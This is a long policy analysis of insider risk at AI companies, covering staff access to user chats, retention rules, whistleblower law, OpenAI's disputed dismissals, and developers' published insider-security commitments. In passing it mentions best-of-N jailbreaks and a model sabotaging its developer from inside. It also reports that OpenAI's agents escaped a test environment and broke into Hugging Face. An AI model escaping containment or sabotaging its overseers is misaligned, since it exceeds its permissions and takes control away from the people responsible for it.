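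The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI learned of a danger and didn't act on it. They don't accuse the employees who read these chats of invading anyone's privacy, and those employees had a legitimate reason to read them. A company that restricts who can read chats therefore needs a quick way for a reviewer to take an alarming chat to someone who can decide whether to call the police. It should also record the reviewer's recommendation, the final decision and the name of the person who made it. If OpenAI has such records, a court could use them to settle much of the dispute.

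OpenAI has since changed its criteria and says it would refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to the police today, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Lower thresholds for concern mean employees read more chats from identifiable users. If a service has 800 million users and its software flags one in 100,000 each month, staff have 8,000 accounts to review each month, nearly all belonging to people who would never hurt anyone.

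### Has a provider confirmed snooping?

In these episodes, OpenAI confirmed an authorized safety review, and Meta defended its contractors' access as part of their work. Neither company confirmed any snooping, which means reading someone's chats out of curiosity or for personal purposes.

In 2010, Google said it had dismissed an engineer, David Barksdale, for breaking its privacy rules, after the website Gawker reported that he had looked into teenagers' accounts. The case predates Gemini, but his job gave him the kind of broad server access that some engineers at chatbot providers also need.

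The lack of confirmation in the Meta and OpenAI episodes is weak evidence about how often employees snoop on chatbot users. A provider may not notice the snooping, and if it does, it may have no duty to disclose it. US state data-breach laws mostly require notice only for listed kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers or medical records, which a chat about a failing marriage may not contain.

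### Saudi lookups at Twitter

Two older cases outside the AI industry give a better idea of what employees can do with loosely guarded user data. Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep Twitter running. Prosecutors say his job did not require private user data, but he could open it anyway. Between May and November 2015, he allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi officials, including at least 33 on which Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information.

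The records contained email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which could help a government identify an anonymous critic. Managers confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. US prosecutors charged him in 2019, but by then they could not arrest him.

His colleague Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, did stand trial. He had accepted a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from a Saudi official while looking up information on critics of the kingdom. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, money laundering and falsifying records, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

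The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2024. A year later, the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors had brought the false-records charge in the right district, a question that does not affect the finding that he acted as a Saudi agent.

Requiring an open case for each lookup would have helped here, because an engineer who opened 33 accounts a day with no cases assigned to him would have stood out in the first week. Removing names from the data would not have helped, because the Saudi officials wanted details about particular people.

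### Ring's bedroom videos

Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, sells home security cameras. According to the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint, Ring once gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to every customer's videos, whether or not they needed it. In the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom."

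A female colleague, rather than any software, caught the Ring employee. She told her supervisor, who at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. The supervisor did not take her report seriously until realizing that the man was watching only attractive women. The FTC said that because Ring had not monitored access, the company had no idea how many other employees had done the same.

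Ring settled without admitting the allegations and said it had fixed the problems years before. It agreed to pay $5.8 million, a small sum for a company owned by Amazon, and to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed. A similar order might force a chatbot provider to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### Opening one conversation for one reason

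Alzabarah and the Ring employee could both browse users' data. Ticketed access prevents this by letting an investigator open only the account in the case she is working on, and only until the case closes or a few hours pass. At a service with 500 million users, 50 investigators with 20 open cases each could open 1,000 accounts between them, whereas with unrestricted access each investigator could open all 500 million.

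An employee who wants to read a user's conversations has to state a reason. Employees in a hurry will type "investigation" into an empty box, so a short list of permitted reasons works better, provided that software checks each selection against a case on file. An investigator could still invent a case to read her neighbor's chats. A company can reduce that risk by having software or a colleague assign cases, so that investigators never choose whose chats they read.

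The system should also record every time an employee views a conversation, and the employee should not be able to erase that record. If auditors check a random 1% of views, they have a 1% chance of catching an employee who snoops once and a 63% chance of catching one who snoops 100 times. Random checks therefore work mainly against habitual snoopers. To catch one-time snooping, the company can use software that compares every view with the list of open cases and alerts an auditor when an employee opens the account of a colleague or a celebrity. Hospitals run similar checks on access to patients' records.

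Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a system that lets some business customers do part of the monitoring of employee access. When an Anthropic employee views a covered prompt or answer, the customer receives a record within two business days. The record gives the time, the message, the employee's team and the reason, either a safety review or an incident response. Customers can then ask about unusual activity, such as 400 safety reviews in an uneventful week.

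Anthropic's records of employee access leave out the employee's name, so a customer can't tell whether 400 views came from one person or several. Customers must request the feature, which covers the API and some uses of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, but no consumer plans. People who discuss their health or marriages on a personal account therefore get no such record, though they have the most reason to fear a curious employee.

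### Masking names and using Clio

Masking software replaces names, addresses and account numbers in a chat before a person reads it. It would have hidden much of what Meta's contractors saw. But if the software catches 98% of identifying details and a chat contains five, about one chat in ten will still show at least one. Some users can also be identified without a name, address or account number, such as a user who mentions her rare illness, her job as a judge and her small town.

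Masking can also hide details that a reviewer needs. A reviewer who believes that a user is about to attack a school, for example, has to find out which school. A company can let reviewers reveal masked details if they give a reason and a second person approves, as it would for access to model weights. In an emergency, it can let them reveal the details first and check the access afterwards.

Employees who study how people use a chatbot often don't need to read any conversations. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which a model reads them instead. The model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar descriptions. The model gives each group a title, and the system removes groups that include too few users. An employee might learn that 2% of conversations are about tax forms without seeing what anyone earns.

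Groups must meet a minimum size because even a general description can expose someone. If only one hospital has been asking about a merger, a group titled "legal questions about a hospital merger" would reveal its plans. Automated checks also look for such disclosures. Anthropic says its employees get no access to the raw conversations when it uses Clio for research or to measure how people use its products.

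But the same minimum group size makes this use of Clio unsuitable for finding a lone dangerous user. It could show that many people write violent fiction, but it would discard a group containing only the Tumbler Ridge suspect. Clio can replace much of the reading that companies do for product research, though abuse investigators still have to open individual chats.

### Encryption and zero retention

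Most providers encrypt stored chats, which protects them if somebody steals a disk but not from an employee whose work tools decrypt the text. Business customers can sometimes hold the encryption key themselves, and the provider cannot read the stored data once they withdraw it. Anthropic offers this, but it can re-encrypt seriously harmful content under a key other than the customer's if the content is needed for an investigation, and it records that step for the customer.

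Google offers business customers client-side encryption, which prevents its employees and systems, including Gemini, from reading the encrypted content. A company can use this to keep its most sensitive documents away from Gemini, but it can't have Gemini work on them while they stay encrypted, because an ordinary chatbot has to process readable text to answer a question.

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store the text after answering a question, so employees have nothing to look up later. SpaceXSI lets a business team's administrator switch this on once the team has deleted its stored files. But if a customer wants to report a fault or the provider suspects an attack, nobody can check what the model answered.

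Providers can also collect less data. In one test, Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to delete all the user data uploaded until then. If the software had sent only the files it needed, employees could not have read the rest.

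### How long to keep conversations

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In a "best-of-N" jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Each exchange may look like an ordinary refusal. An espionage campaign can be even harder to recognize, because each request may be a harmless programming task. A provider that deletes every request immediately can't compare them later.

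On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring conversations with its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it, for example after software flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each view. Anthropic has since told some organizations that they may use Fable, one of these models, without retention.

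The customers had good reason to want zero retention, because a law firm or hospital that bought it no longer had to trust any Anthropic employee with stored text. Under the new policy, Anthropic stores the text, so the customer has to trust the approved reviewers and the people who maintain the storage. Anyone who breaks into their accounts could also misuse the text. The protections make misuse less likely but don't rule it out.

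The number of conversations an insider could search grows in proportion to how long the provider stores them. A provider that receives 10 million conversations a day would hold 300 million if it stored them for 30 days and about 18 billion if it stored them for five years.

The safety benefit of longer storage doesn't grow in the same way. An attacker who tries 300 versions of a request within a month has to send ten a day, and 30 days of logs are easily enough to reveal the pattern. To stay below five requests in any 30-day window, the attacker could send only about one a week, and the 300 attempts would take nearly six years. Longer storage mainly helps against patient attackers who need only a few successful requests, and against those who spread their requests over many accounts. State-backed groups may do both, so the extra benefit is real, but it seems unlikely to justify keeping everyone's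 chats for years.

A company can keep different records for different periods. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its safety software assigns to them for up to seven. A score takes up almost no space and reveals much less than the conversation, although a record that someone once triggered an alarm about suicide is still sensitive. Flagged chats need the tightest access controls because, though a small share of all chats, they contain a high concentration of the threats, confessions and illegal requests that a blackmailer would look for.

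Deleting all chats quickly could destroy evidence that police later need. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account about eight months before the shooting. Under a strict 30-day limit, her flagged chats would have been gone by the time the police had reason to ask for them. A rule that kept flagged chats for two years and deleted the rest after 30 days would have preserved hers while still deleting nearly everyone else's.

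## Internal reporting, leaks and whistleblowers

A colleague caught the Ring employee who watched customers' bedroom videos, and a tip from outside Anthropic exposed the misused API key. Tips also uncovered 43% of the 1,921 fraud cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey, more than three times as many as any other method. About half the tips came from employees. The survey leaves out undiscovered frauds, and colleagues have less to notice when an engineer memorizes a training method than when a clerk forges invoices. But a teammate may hear the engineer ask about a project she isn't part of, which no log would record.

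Employees also report dangers that the company itself creates. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it after a former OpenAI employee spoke up, as Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman.

### How a program can silence the people it needs

Suppose three people notice something wrong, and each has a 40% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 78%. If a colleague's dismissal makes them nervous and lowers each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report drops to 39%.

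An insider-risk program can help identify people who leak documents or report concerns anonymously, even if nobody intends it to. The logs used to catch a thief also show who opened a document that a journalist later quoted. If an anonymous report describes a file that only six people have opened, the logs give the company six candidates. Information tenting, which limits access to the staff who need it, makes that group smaller. A hotline run by an outside firm, which staff can reach from their own phones, keeps the call out of the company's records, but the contents of the report may still point to its author.

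### Four acts that look alike in a log

A thief and a whistleblower may both open documents outside their own projects and send information to somebody outside the company. A program has to tell at least four acts apart:

- In theft for gain, an insider takes information to profit from it or to help a rival or a government. Ding took Google's files while he was setting up a competing company.
- In a leak to the press, an insider gives a journalist information without permission. On September 1, 2026, The Information published an article about an unreleased technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it raised. Nobody has publicly identified its source.
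- In a report to a regulator, an insider tells a government body about suspected wrongdoing. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald (2024).
- In contact with an outside safety evaluator, an employee shares information with people who test the company's models or examine its failures. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked METR to investigate a security incident.

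The company usually wants contact with evaluators, so disputes about it tend to be about how much an employee shared and through which channel. A leak to the press may alert the public to a real danger, but it also gives information to competitors.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers that train the largest models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk." The act defines that as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

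SB 53's whistleblower protection leaves out most employees. It covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes contractors and a data-center engineer who happens to see something alarming. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An older California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but many dangerous practices in AI development are legal.

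SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

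Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report inside the company or to an authority. In limited cases it also protects people who go public, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, a researcher employed in San Francisco probably cannot rely on it.

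The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees and contractors immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or lose the right to some damages. The immunity covers only liability for the disclosure, so it doesn't stop the company from firing the employee or excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

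| Act | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | US trade-secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft for gain | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Leak to the press | Not protected | Protected in limited cases | Not protected |
| Report to a regulator | Protected for covered employees, on the listed subjects | Protected if it concerns a breach of the act | Immunity from liability, no protection from dismissal |
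| Contact with an outside evaluator | Not protected | Usually not protected | Lawful if the company has authorized it |

An employee who talks to an evaluator therefore depends almost entirely on her employer's permission. This is awkward because an evaluator may understand a technical warning much better than a state attorney general's office.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

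Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms and released most former staff from them.

On June 4, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, but gave few details of those concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* According to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024), the signatories asked AI companies to let researchers raise safety concerns, both internally and in public, without fear of retaliation.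 They accepted that trade secrets need protection, but wanted companies to tolerate public disclosure of risks where no adequate internal process existed.

The SEC complaint followed in July. The whistleblowers alleged that employees had to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Whistleblower Network News reported that five senators led by Brian Schatz asked about the agreements. Senator Charles Grassley sent a separate letter. Schatz's office also asked whether OpenAI followed its own rules for suppliers, which required them to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a reporting channel.

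Confidentiality agreements can legitimately protect trade secrets, but a ban on criticism adds nothing to that protection. It applies to opinions as well as secrets, and it discourages former employees from giving the kind of warning that Microsoft's test in India needed.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

A month before the Vox story, OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

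That June, Aschenbrenner said human resources had given him a warning after he wrote a memo criticizing OpenAI's security and shared it with board members. By his account, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said this was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

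An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his account of its security. Both sides agree that he shared a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether this broke a rule that OpenAI normally enforced and whether his criticism made the penalty heavier. Records of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same could answer both questions, but they are not public.

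### What company policies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can report concerns to a manager, to human resources, legal or compliance staff, or to an "integrity line" that accepts anonymous reports. The policy prohibits retaliation against people who report in good faith and confirms that staff may report to government agencies.

In the same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out its safety commitments, that staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive would go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns or to hide that such an agreement exists. That promise quite directly addresses the terms that caused the trouble at OpenAI. In its general code of conduct,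 Google's parent, Alphabet, forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible violation or take part in an investigation.

A ban on retaliation is hard to rely on, because a company accused of it will usually say it acted for some other reason. A mishandled document is an especially convenient reason, since most people who work with sensitive material have broken a handling rule at some point. An internal reporting channel can also deliver a warning to executives who then don't act on it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents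 escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Korbak's work with METR concerned the Hugging Face break-in, which his colleague Mikita Balesni also helped investigate. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI had found the recorder in its conference room a day earlier, but no public information connects it to the dismissals.

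OpenAI said the three safety team members it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no specifics.

The researchers answered on October 8 with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they gave The Information its story about Astra and believe that all their outside contacts were within their jobs. Each of them had a different case to answer:

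- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three argue that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was seeking agreement among AI companies to keep their models monitorable, which required talking to outsiders. The letter describes him as coordinating with board members and senior executives, checking in with his managers and removing sensitive details before he shared anything.
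- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it, but they did not. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It said it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns and was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). Balesni says he believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Associated Press via ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

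More details appeared in mid-October. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Constantin also reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. California generally bars employers from demanding employees' private messages, but allows reasonable requests in a misconduct investigation.

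OpenAI has a serious argument, because an unpublished model design is an algorithmic secret and the company can't check what it lost once Signal messages delete themselves. It may also be unable to explain the violation publicly without revealing more of the secret. But many people who care about privacy routinely use disappearing messages, and deletion removes innocent conversations as well as incriminating ones. If the employees discussed company business, the setting shows that they chose an unsuitable channel for it, but not that they leaked a design.

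The identity of the outsiders makes the case more awkward for OpenAI. A follow-up letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, says OpenAI had itself referred Congress to assessments by METR and Redwood Research. On October 29, Casar and 19 colleagues asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by November 13. The best evidence would be OpenAI's rules at the time and its managers' messages to the three, but neither is public.

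### Who investigates when the suspect is a critic?

An ordinary leak investigation can single out critics even if the investigators have no bias. Suppose 200 employees have read a leaked document, and 20 of them are safety researchers. The investigators list every reader who was in touch with an outside AI researcher that month. The list includes 18 of the safety researchers and 18 of the other 180 readers. Safety researchers are then half the list, though they are only a tenth of the readers. Because of her job, a safety researcher is nine times as likely as another reader to come under investigation.

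Managers can also deliberately misuse an investigation. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior hire. They did not find the author, and British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for the attempt. The staff presumably used the same skills in legitimate investigations.

One remedy is to have security staff investigate what left the company and how, while compliance staff receive concerns and keep the names of those who raised them confidential. But if security staff have to ask whether an employee has filed a complaint before they search her messages, the answer exposes her. Compliance could instead review every proposed search and dismissal, so that its involvement doesn't reveal who has complained. These reviews take time, and a thief could file a safety complaint for protection.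 A complaint should therefore not stop an investigation or prevent the company from suspending the employee's access. It should only keep the people she complained about from deciding what happens to her.

Outside lawyers are further removed from the executives an employee has criticized, but the company chooses them, pays them and usually controls whether anyone else reads their findings. OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's brief removal in 2023, and the company published only a summary. An outside investigation is more credible if board members commission it and the dismissed employee can answer the specific allegations. Korbak and his colleagues complain of rumors about a board-level memo that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

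Unlike lawyers, directors can overrule an executive. They could not review every alert, but they could review each proposed dismissal for mishandling information when the employee has raised a safety concern in the past year, which at most companies would mean a handful of cases. The review would have to come before the dismissal, since the three researchers reached OpenAI's oversight bodies only after theirs. Any director who had dealt with the employee might be a witness and would need to step aside. This could apply to the directors Balesni says he worked with and those who received Aschenbrenner's memo.

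A written list of permitted outside contacts is the cheapest of these measures. It would name the organization, the subjects employees may discuss, the channel they must use and someone who can approve exceptions within a day. In METR's investigation, for example, the list might have allowed Korbak to discuss the agents' logs, but not the model's design, through a company account that kept the messages. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. The company would also benefit, because it could show which rule an employee had broken.

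Such a list has drawbacks, since evaluators often learn most from informal conversations and a company could leave its harshest critics off. The list must also state that employees can still report to regulators, or it could break the law. A list would have addressed much of the argument about Korbak but little of the one about Wang's email access, and it would not have shown whether Aschenbrenner's memo increased his penalty. In the latter two cases, the company could have someone outside the employee's management line set the penalty. That person would see what the employee did and how the company had punished similar conduct before, but not what the employee had criticized.

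## What AI companies have disclosed about their insider-risk programs

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House they would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights. xAI accepted the same wording at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The promise didn't specify which insiders a company should be able to stop or how an outsider could check that it can. Some companies have since answered these questions in their safety frameworks, which explain how they handle severe risks from their models. Anthropic has published the most about insiders.

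### Anthropic's early plans

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed required safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. The lower standard, ASL-2, was meant to stop opportunistic attackers, but it already called for an insider-risk program that ties access to job roles.

In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for the stricter ASL-3 standard, in a description it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). They included several clearance levels for staff and an insider-threat program that would encourage employees to report risks. Outside testers would simulate insider attacks, and specialists would search the offices for hidden devices. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights to detect anyone who opened them.

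The plans covered training techniques as well as model weights, so they went further than the ASL-3 security standard, which covers only the theft of weights. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding.

### The footnote of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security is supposed to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still lists "internal employees" among the attackers covered, but a footnote limits this to "basic insider risk." The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. It also excludes all state-compromised insiders. Before the change, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

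"Sophisticated" and "basic" here describe a person's access rather than their skill. An engineer who can request the weights counts as sophisticated even if she is clumsy.

| Insider | Before May 14, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson with no access to systems that process weights, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Engineer with permanent access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
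| Engineer who can request access for a few hours, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Salesperson working for a foreign government | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |
| Engineer with access, working for a foreign government | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

Anthropic's standard now excludes the people who can most easily get to the weights. Anthropic still has controls on them, such as requiring a second person to approve an engineer's request for access, but it doesn't claim that these controls would stop them from stealing the weights.

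The boundary is also unclear in the important case of an insider recruited by a rival. Corporate espionage teams remain covered, but a rival's easiest method might be to recruit an engineer who works with the weights. The footnote presumably excludes that engineer even if a rival is paying her.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision." Eight days after the change took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would have had to show that the model's weights were highly protected against most employees with access to them. It is not publicly known whether the company could have shown this at the time.

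### Was the exclusion justified?

Two dangers would trigger Anthropic's ASL-3 security. The first was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic argued that this danger comes mainly from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It thought employees did not change the risk much because relatively few of them could steal the model. The second danger was a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic was concerned that such a model would itself sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without any theft.

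The argument about weapons holds up fairly well if the thief is a spy, because a government would probably keep the stolen weights to itself, and Anthropic assumed that such a model would add little to what a state could already do. The argument is weaker if an idealist publishes the weights, because anybody with enough computing power could then run the model without safeguards.

If 200 engineers have access to the model weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 2% a year. A universal jailbreak may well be more likely, but Anthropic can patch a jailbreak and cannot recall published weights. A leak is less likely because few employees have access, but it would be just as harmful.

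### A recommendation that covers the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaces the policy's earlier lists of required controls with two sets of measures, one that the company plans for itself and one that it recommends to the whole industry.

The recommendations on insiders go much further than ASL-3. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not use its AI to do much more catastrophic harm. The developer would probably need rules for how staff use models internally, and compartments, controls or monitoring to stop people from getting around them. Anthropic applies this to employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO."

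This covers harm that an insider can do without copying anything. An executive might order staff to remove an internal model's safeguards, then use the model to plan a cyberattack. A privileged engineer might secretly alter a model before release. An egress limit would not prevent either act.

Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers stopped to meet them while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. But if Anthropic had such a model, or would have one imminently, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, it promises to require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations and to delay development if necessary. That condition is hard to meet while rivals are as close as they are now.

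Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps the wording on insiders but changes when it applies. In the February version, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Under the July version, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research.

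At the lowest threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, the recommended security measures are precautions against opportunistic theft, with no mention of insiders. A developer could therefore follow all of them without addressing the risk from an engineer with access to the weights.

Some of Anthropic's plans are more binding than others. The company says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also promises to keep its practices in line with the controls described in its Risk Reports, or to report noteworthy changes. Its plan to monitor all critical AI development is a public goal, and the company says such goals are "not hard commitments."

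### What the two Risk Reports add

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3 but gave a different reason. In 2025 it had argued that protection against them was unnecessary. In 2026 it said that this protection would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved." Both could be true, but if the protection is unnecessary, the exclusion can stay for as long as the dangers stay the same, whereas if Anthropic can't yet provide it, the exclusion is a gap that becomes more serious as the models improve.

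The report lists ten controls on model weights. Egress limits, second-person approval, automated anomaly detection and a block on writing weights to outside storage would hinder an insider using their own account. Hardware keys, hourly logins and rules that reject requests from unapproved network locations mainly stop an outsider using a stolen account.

The August 2026 report repeats the ten controls and the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic is being candid about its own security, but its claim about competitors is harder to assess because they publish so little.

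Anthropic also expects the defense to get harder because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because attackers are improving faster than defenses. It notes that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it closes other ways of using or copying its models without safeguards. By the same logic, an employee with access becomes more valuable to recruit.

Anthropic disclosed less about weaknesses in its August public version than in its February one. In February, it marked one redaction in the list of ten controls, on second-person approval. According to ai.rud.is, in August it withheld caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has an approval rule but can't tell whether some employees can bypass it.

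### What the other companies say

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for need-to-know access and temporary permissions to help secure models rated "High" in dangerous capability. The company's description of GPT-5 that August listed "Insider-Risk programs" among its security efforts but did not explain which insiders they were designed to stop. OpenAI's job advertisements give more detail about what the staff of such a program do.

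The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends security around SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that can automate it. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, so the framework does not recommend that protection for a model that crosses only the weapons threshold. Google's actual controls may be stricter. The framework's first version, published in 2024, described specific limits on employees, such as preventing people outside the core research team from accessing weights on their own authority. Google later replaced that list with the RAND levels.

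Microsoft has been clearer than most AI companies, saying in February 2025 that security for its high-risk models should protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, a standard similar to RAND's SL3. It restricts access to the weights of its most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams. Unlike Anthropic, it does not separate insiders by their access, so it is unclear whether Microsoft expects its security to stop a malicious engineer on one of those teams.

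Meta's framework, also from February 2025, allows only a core research team to access a high-risk model. For critical-risk models, it limits access to a small number of experts, and Meta promises to protect them against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition gives Meta considerable freedom to decide that a control is too expensive.

Amazon's framework from the same month relies partly on Nitro, a server design that prevents the company's cloud staff from logging in to customers' machines. Nitro protects well against a curious data-center technician but much less against a researcher who has permission to work on the model.

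In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. An employee could be such an actor, but xAI did not say whether the claim covered its own staff.

Companies revise these texts often, so the table gives their dates.

| Company and text | Insiders covered | Controls named | Level claimed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
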